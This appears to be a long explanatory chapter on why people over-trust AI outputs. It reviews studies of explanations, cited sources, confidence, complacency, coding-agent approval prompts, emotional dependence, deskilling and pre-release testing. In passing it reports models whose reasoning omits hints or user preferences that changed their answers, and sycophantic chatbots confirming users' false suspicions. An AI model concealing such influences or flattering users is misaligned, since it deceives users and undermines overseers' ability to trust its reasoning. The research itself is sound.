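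On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% on the questions the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help and learned to discount its advice. They also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

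*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports conditions in which explanations did help. In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

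In the largest mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they were not just rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. The route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium ones. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. They conclude that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task oneself.

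These explanations made errors unusually easy to see, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible break in the route. When a chatbot invents a court ruling and explains its significance, the paragraph may contain no comparable sign of the error.

### The verifiability argument

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) generalise this observation in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain mathematical puzzles. Colouring a large network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. A highlighted route through a maze is similarly easy to check.

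Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how a program reached its answer but don't let users check whether the answer is right. For example, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list age and prior arrests as the factors that counted most. Nobody can tell from that list whether the defendant will in fact reoffend. It will reassure readers who agree with the prediction, and those who disagree can easily explain it away.

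Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. A person and an AI together did better than either alone in all five results where the explanation allowed this, and in three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's advice and confidence score had achieved as much without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. At least one entry is open to dispute. They list a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had listed it among the studies in which the team did not beat the AI. Fok and Weld also acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree, so deciding where each study belongs takes some judgement.

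Some answers are hard to verify no matter how they are explained. If an AI suggests a maze exit and shows a route that runs through a wall, the user can tell that the route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. A lawyer who finds that a cited case does not support a rule knows the citation is bad, but the rule may still be good law. Advice about the future gives users little to check.

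An explanation can also lead users to check the wrong thing. If the clothing shop's chatbot quotes the returns policy, the customer with the coat can confirm that the answer matches the document. But if the shop forgot to replace last year's policy, the quotation will make her more confident in a wrong answer.

### Sources and justifications in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually justify their answers without being asked, and many can add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both features with 308 US adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without a justification and with or without three links. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly unaided. They counted Theta's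 answer as accepted if the person's final answer agreed with it.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | −11.0 points |
| Justification | 82.8% | 78.2% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% | +3.0 points |

The differences are negative because the wrong answers to the chosen questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. Many people who agreed with a wrong answer might therefore have chosen it without Theta, so the effect of each feature is more informative than the level of acceptance. Justifications raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 6.

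Adding a justification to the sources leads people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Suppose people behaved the same way with a tool that gave 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. With sources alone, they would accept about 661 of the right answers and 68 of the 100 wrong ones. With both features, they would accept about 719 right answers and 77 wrong ones, an increase of 58 and 9. A firm that cares about average performance might want the justification, but a pharmacy might not. The calculation is rough because people might well treat a more accurate tool differently.

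Three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory justifications, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so differences between those questions and the others may explain part of the gap.

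Links help most directly if people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people open more links. People who opened a link still answered incorrectly nearly two-thirds of the time, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

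Real products often provide worse sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites earlier research showing that popular AI applications frequently make statements that their sources do not support, and sometimes invent the sources. Participants in the experiment said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A bad link might therefore make the many people who never open it more likely to accept the answer, but the experiment did not test this.

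Some bad citations are also harder to catch than others. Users can usually spot an invented source by opening the link or searching for the title. If the source is real but does not support the claim, as with most of the false quotations in *Noland*, they have to find and read the relevant passage. If the source is wrong or out of date, they need another source.

### What readers notice in a model's reasoning

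Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer. Depending on the product, users see all of this text, a summary or nothing. A deployer that runs an open model itself can read the full text, while customers of a hosted model see what the provider chooses to return. More text gives users more to check, but they can still miss errors.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one piece of reasoning about whether an action in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the pieces, and they asked the workers directly whether the reasoning contained one.

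| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest to notice. Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where the researchers had planted none, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing or objecting to something else. Park and colleagues separately checked reasoning from six models and found that omissions were also the most common type of error. In ordinary advice, a paragraph about a medicine that leaves out a dangerous interaction may read just as smoothly as a complete one.

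Moral questions are a hard test because they often have no agreed answer for readers to check against. But the researchers told people to look for errors, which chatbots seldom do, so readers may notice even fewer without that prompt.

The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people catch errors, and people do not necessarily prefer the most useful layout. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats with 50 participants, using arithmetic, factual and logic problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved, and planted errors in some of the solutions. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found and located errors better in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning and reported high trust and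 little willingness to check. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, 27 out of 140 in their first batch, so the results may not hold for harder problems.

Long reasoning is tiring to read. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described it as repetitive and badly organised, and lost track when the model corrected itself or jumped to a new idea. To check a step, they had to search the web or rely on what they already knew. In user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model took more mental effort to read than summaries of it, but a summary may leave out the faulty step.

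### Whether the reasoning reveals what changed the answer

Readers often treat the displayed steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* saw ChatGPT's justifications roughly this way. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what led to the answer, and they commonly test this by planting hints.

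Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. If the reasoning on a chemistry question gives only chemical arguments for C, a reader can't tell that the remark influenced the answer.

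Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, in about 29% of the hinted runs. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for telltale words such as "professor". The table gives results for seven of the models.

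| Model | Hint acknowledged in reasoning (AI judge) | Telltale words in reasoning | Telltale words in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

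Across all 12 models, the telltale words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will often miss an influence recorded in the reasoning. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but some of it may arise because final answers are usually short and omit most of the reasoning.

The two hints that models acknowledged least often resemble things people say in ordinary conversation. Models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own in 35.5% of cases and the professor's opinion in 53.9%, compared with 79.4% for a leaked answer key. This matters for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a pain in her chest and adds that it is probably nothing. If the chatbot agrees with her and gives only medical reasons, she may take its answer for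 an independent second opinion.

The rates depend heavily on the method. A second procedure, which combined a word search with a vote of three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. Young reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas his figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The test may also count some faithful reasoning as unfaithful. A model whose answer varies between two options can switch to the hinted one by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention.

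Documents can also influence a model's answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views. This information was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails and notes. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that followed the preference included a decision to tailor them.

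All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. An assistant that searches a manager's inbox before drafting a briefing could therefore slant the briefing towards her views without any sign of this in its reasoning.

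The order of the steps can mislead readers too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with internal signals of which answer they were heading for. The models had often settled on an answer before the text reached it, and then kept writing plausible steps. These models were fairly small, and none of the three 2026 studies tested the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose rates could be higher or lower.

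Displayed reasoning is more informative on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which it tended to be faithful when the model needed the written steps to get the answer right. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. If each line of a calculation is correct, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the answer. Faithfulness matters more when the user cannot check the answer and treats the reasoning as evidence that the model had good grounds for its answer.

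### Expressed confidence

A confidence score can show users which answers to check without making them read an argument. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are correct. But even perfectly calibrated scores may not help users find errors. A tool that is right 90% of the time could mark every answer as 90% certain, which would give users no reason to check one answer rather than another. If it instead marked half of 1,000 answers as 99% certain and the other half as 81% certain, and both scores were accurate, the first half would contain 5 errors and the second half 95. A careful user could then find most of the errors by checking only the second half.

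The confidence scores in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues came close to this. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half with lower confidence. But the model's raw scores were poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks, and the researchers had to correct them using examples with known answers. A deployer can do the same for a narrow task if it has such examples and access to the scores.

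Users of a general chatbot usually see no confidence score, so they have to judge confidence from the wording. Park and colleagues randomly varied the wording of the reasoning, so its tone was unrelated to its quality. Readers had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that" than when its tone was neutral. Readers of the confident versions did not report more trust in the system.

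The features that accompany an answer also affect users' confidence in their own judgement. In the Theta experiment, people who received a wrong answer with nothing attached rated their confidence in their final answer at an average of 4.92 out of 7. When the wrong answer came with a justification and sources, average confidence rose to 5.61, but only 23.1% of those final answers were correct. When Theta was right and showed both features, confidence was only slightly higher, at 5.83, although 79.9% of final answers were correct.

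## How checking changes as people use a system

A link or a confidence score helps only people who look at it. How closely they look depends partly on how well the tool has worked for them so far. Someone who has used a chatbot at work for six months may find their own experience with it more relevant than any published test score, but that experience leaves out any errors they didn't notice.

### Judging an error rate from noticed errors

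Suppose an office worker uses an AI tool to summarise contracts. The tool gets 5% of the summaries wrong, but she notices only one error in five, so it seems to her to be wrong 1% of the time. Checking a summary against the contract takes her 3 minutes. An error that she misses costs her 100 minutes later. Checking is worth the time when

error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

At the true error rate, she loses an average of 5 minutes (5% of 100) on each summary she doesn't check, so a 3-minute check is worthwhile. At the lower rate she mistakenly perceives, the expected loss is 1 minute, so she reasonably concludes that checking wastes time. If she stops, over 1,000 summaries she saves 3,000 minutes of checking but can expect to lose 5,000 minutes to errors.

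The example assumes that a check always catches the error. If checks catch only some errors, they save less time, and at a true error rate of 5% they are no longer worthwhile if they catch fewer than 60% of errors. The example also assumes that she loses all the time a missed error takes up. If she loses only 10 of the 100 minutes and a colleague loses the other 90, her expected loss is half a minute even at the true rate, and she has little reason to check unless she cares about the colleague's time.

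A user who misjudges a tool's error rate will find it hard to correct her estimate, because the tool is opaque and she has no measured rate to compare it with. She is also unlikely to notice if the tool gets worse. Even if she recognised every error, a rise in the true rate from 4% to 8% would be hard to detect over 50 answers. If she notices only one error in five, she has a 67% chance of noticing none in 50 answers at the 4% rate, and a 45% chance at the 8% rate.

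When a user checks a tool's output less, her estimate of its error rate also gets worse. She found some of the earlier errors only by checking, and once she stops, she learns only of those that cause visible trouble. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and one error in 20 causes visible trouble, it will seem to be wrong 0.25% of the time, and she will feel that she was right to stop.

Noticed errors can also make a tool seem worse than it is. A person who sees a glaring mistake among the first ten answers may put the error rate at 10% and give up on a good tool. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes how some doctors who examine the bowel with AI assistance grow reluctant to use the software after seeing it make errors, while others defer to it even when their own judgement is more accurate. How obvious the errors are may matter as much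 as their number. People will check a tool that misspells names more than one that occasionally drops a clause from a contract.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance in which people weigh the system's perceived error rate, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. They add that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept an answer without checking it when a task demands more than they can process.

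### Complacency and rare errors

Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested for it with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the gauges and dealt with faults. The routine missed some faults, which participants had to catch themselves.

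The routine's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between these levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the faults the routine missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the faults well in both conditions.

Constant reliability and competing work therefore both seem to matter. A doctor who has a full waiting room and uses a note-taking tool that behaves the same way every day faces both conditions. However, the participants were not pilots and risked nothing by missing a fault. It is also hard to say how much they should have looked at the gauges, because doing so took attention away from steering.

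Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found complacency among experts as well as novices, mostly when people had several tasks at once. Practice alone did not remove it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. They attribute both to people paying less attention to the other evidence, either by looking at less of it or by looking at it without taking it in.

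People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, even without a machine to rely on. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in images cluttered with other objects, a simplified version of luggage screening. The table applies their miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images with a target | Targets in 1,000 images | Share missed | Targets missed |
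|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The share of targets that people missed more than quadrupled, but the number they missed fell, because targets became rarer much faster than people became worse at finding them. If people's miss rate for AI errors rises in the same way as errors become rarer, a tenfold drop in the error rate, from 10% to 1%, would cut the number of missed errors only about fivefold.

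Part of the effect may come from hasty button presses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last response, although Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in more realistic luggage images. Reading a legal brief is also quite different from searching these images, because an invented quotation can look exactly like a real one, while anyone who looked long enough could see the target in an image.

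### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents give their users more to check than chatbots do, because they run commands and change files. For a long time, the default in Anthropic's Claude Code was to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and the company suspects that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were harmless.

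Anthropic also ran a more direct test, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it could do no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, so the acceptance rate of wrong outputs in the four-factor formula was 86.4%.

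Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with vigilance fading with repetition. Some of the gap may instead arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. They may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Even so, the catch rate on clearly dangerous commands was 13.6%, and the true rate could be much higher than that and approval requests would still not look like a strong safeguard.

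The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a piece of work, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans may need changes more often, but users also see far fewer of them. Judging a plan requires an opinion about the project, whereas most action requests are routine.

Many people turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and about 62% of users had at some point used that mode or turned off approval requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Their reasons probably vary, but dozens of requests a day give people a reason to switch the safeguard off.

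In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found supervision tiring also reported approving more code that they didn't fully understand. This fits the flight simulation, in which people monitored badly only when they had other work. But the survey relies on self-reports and shows only an association, so tiredness may not be the cause. Difficult code, for example, could be both more tiring to supervise and harder to understand.

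When the survey asked developers what would make them give an agent more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a way to observe it, or a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to set exactly what the agent could access, change and delete, and then not have to watch every step.

### Less supervision, or a different kind

An experienced user who stops approving each action may still be monitoring the system in another way. Evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026 and compares users by how many sessions they had completed.

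People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from the user's message until the agent stops.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because the agent already stops for approval. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is a plausible way to supervise software development, because people can run the finished program and see whether it works. Reading each command before it runs may be a poor use of their time, particularly if they catch as few bad commands as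 the testers did.

Interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance, though. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, but only 32% of interruptions were for this reason. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

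The size of the change is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often. They interrupt nine times per 100 turns, up from five. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions without any approval roughly doubles. We can't tell whether the four extra interruptions make up for the lost approvals without knowing how many bad actions each method catches.

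The comparison also mixes changes in people with differences between people. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may have been more willing to let it run from the beginning. The default settings required approval, so some users may simply have taken time to find the alternative. Learning whether individuals become less careful would require following the same people and measuring how many wrong actions they let through at each stage, which Anthropic did not do.

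Independent data show that many users keep criticizing an agent's work. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting what it did or reporting that something had failed. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in the version developers saved to the project.

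Developers discarded less code when they left more of the writing to the agent. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that either better output or less scrutiny could explain the difference. An automatic scan found about 3.2 times as many new security problems per saved line in the agent-written sessions as in the shared ones, which makes better output a less convincing explanation. The scan result doesn't prove that users were careless, because the two kinds of session may have involved different work and scans can raise false alarms.

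Among the developers Baumann and colleagues studied, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% some months later. These developers were early adopters who work in public, so others may behave differently. The study's headline figures also don't separate new users from experienced ones.

Supervising an agent by interrupting it can also fail because the interruption comes too late. A developer can undo a bad edit but may not be able to recall an email or restore a deleted database. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. Requiring approval beforehand can prevent mistakes in those actions that a later intervention couldn't undo, provided the person reads the request. Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because they would cause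 friction without necessarily improving safety. The company also benefits when its agents can run for longer, but its argument doesn't rule out requiring approval for the few irreversible actions.

The change may be less benign outside software, since a lawyer, for example, cannot test a contract by running it. Anthropic notes that people may move to this kind of supervision more slowly or in a different form in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

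### When users like the answer

In personal conversations, a user may have no failing program to show that something is wrong, and may judge the chatbot by whether its answers feel helpful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. AI models, rather than the researchers, read and rated the conversations.

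They looked for three ways a conversation could leave people less in control of their lives. It could give them false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential", with "potential" included because a single conversation rarely shows what someone did afterwards. The idea overlaps with overreliance but is broader, since it also covers decisions that may have no correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner.

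Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Claude most often created a risk of false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and less often by inventing information. In one group of conversations, it repeatedly confirmed people's suspicions that family members or government agencies were following them.

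In the conversations, users rarely tried to test these beliefs against reality. In most of the groups Sharma and colleagues examined, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Someone who receives only agreement may notice no errors, unlike the worker with the contracts, who notices one in five.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it also scored above average. But those in which users appeared to have acted against their own values scored well below average, often because users said they regretted a message that Claude had written for them.

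People may therefore penalise a chatbot for a harm they recognise and reward it for one they don't, which limits what developers can learn from ratings. But the people who give ratings are not typical users. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so it's not clear that they liked the risky part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may also want to be told what to do.

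The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. The data don't follow individuals over time, so they can't show whether people became less critical as they got used to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest several other explanations, such as people becoming more willing to disclose personal problems. Users may also send fewer ratings about simple failures as models improve, which would make risky conversations a larger share of those rated.

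### Dependence and emotional use

Overreliance concerns a single output or task, while dependence is a lasting pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for people who routinely let an AI replace their own judgement and learning in tasks they could do themselves. Each can occur without the other. A pharmacist who accepts one wrong dose from an AI tool on a busy day has overrelied on it without depending on it. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may never accept a wrong answer and still not learn to write.

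Dependence can also be emotional. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined this in two 2025 studies. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average over all users would give little information about the people most at risk.

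In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

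The experiment randomised the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. Neither study measured how often people accepted wrong answers. Emotional dependence could plausibly make people less willing to question a chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual harm in risky conversations where users were strongly attached to the chatbot. That is also only an association, and a person in a crisis might be both more attached and more easily misled.

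### Loss of skill

Long use can also weaken the skills people need to catch errors. Losing a skill does little harm if the skill is narrow and the tool is reliable, as with mental arithmetic and calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are different because they are less reliable and because people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement, the same skills needed to check the output. If this is right, people could accept a larger share of wrong outputs over the years even if they spend as much time checking as before.

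The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. When doctors find adenomas in a larger share of their patients, fewer of their patients develop bowel cancer after the examination. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval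 for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are harder to rule out, because the study observed ordinary practice without assigning doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Once the centres had AI, they may have used it for different kinds of patients from those they examined without it. Detection could also have already been falling, or it could have varied with the season. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

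A newer trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
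|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started, but a meaningful loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a small improvement to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. For the inexperienced doctors, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary practice may have offset any loss from using AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

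The experienced doctors in Norway had also gained nothing from the AI while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been unenthusiastic about the software. If they paid it little attention, they had little chance to become dependent on it, so their steady results are weaker evidence about doctors who do rely on such a system.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients in the same months that they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland, if real, might fade once the AI is gone. They cite earlier work in which doctors' eyes travelled over less of the screen when they had AI assistance. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may still know how to recognise an adenoma but search less actively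 when the software is off. If so, hospitals that switch between assisted and unassisted procedures would run a greater risk than those that had given up the AI.

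## What tests before release measure and what they leave out

The colonoscopy studies followed doctors for months in their own hospitals. Tests before a chatbot's release are usually much shorter, and in most of them nobody acts on the answers.

### What each kind of test measures

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on ChatGPT updates at the time. The company scored each new version on benchmarks such as mathematics and coding, and tested the safety of its answers to dangerous or sensitive prompts, for example about suicide. For the most capable models and risky new products, it also used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model fail. Expert staff spent many hours talking to each new model to see how it behaved. The company also gave the new version to a few users in an A/B test and looked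 at their ratings and how they used it.

| Test | What it produces | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Share of set questions the model gets wrong | e, on those questions |
| Safety test | Share of risky prompts with an unacceptable answer | e, for a few kinds of harmful output |
| Red teaming | Examples of failures that a determined tester can provoke | Shows that e is above zero, but not how large it is |
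| Expert trial | Experts' impressions after long use | e, roughly |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | N, and whether users like the answers |

Most of these tests measure the error rate on whatever questions the testers chose. None measures a, the acceptance rate of wrong outputs. The A/B test comes closest, since real users read the answers, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was right or what the user did with it. To measure a, the developer would have to know which answers were wrong and find out who acted on them. The developer also can't easily measure c in advance, because the deployer decides what later checks to use.

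Even a known error rate did not necessarily delay a release. OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It used tests of hallucination, which would include invented case law like that in *Noland*, more to track progress than to block launches.

### Tests without a user

The best evidence on what such tests miss comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten medical scenarios to three language models and to members of the public who could ask those models for help. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each situation should consider.

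The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

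| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

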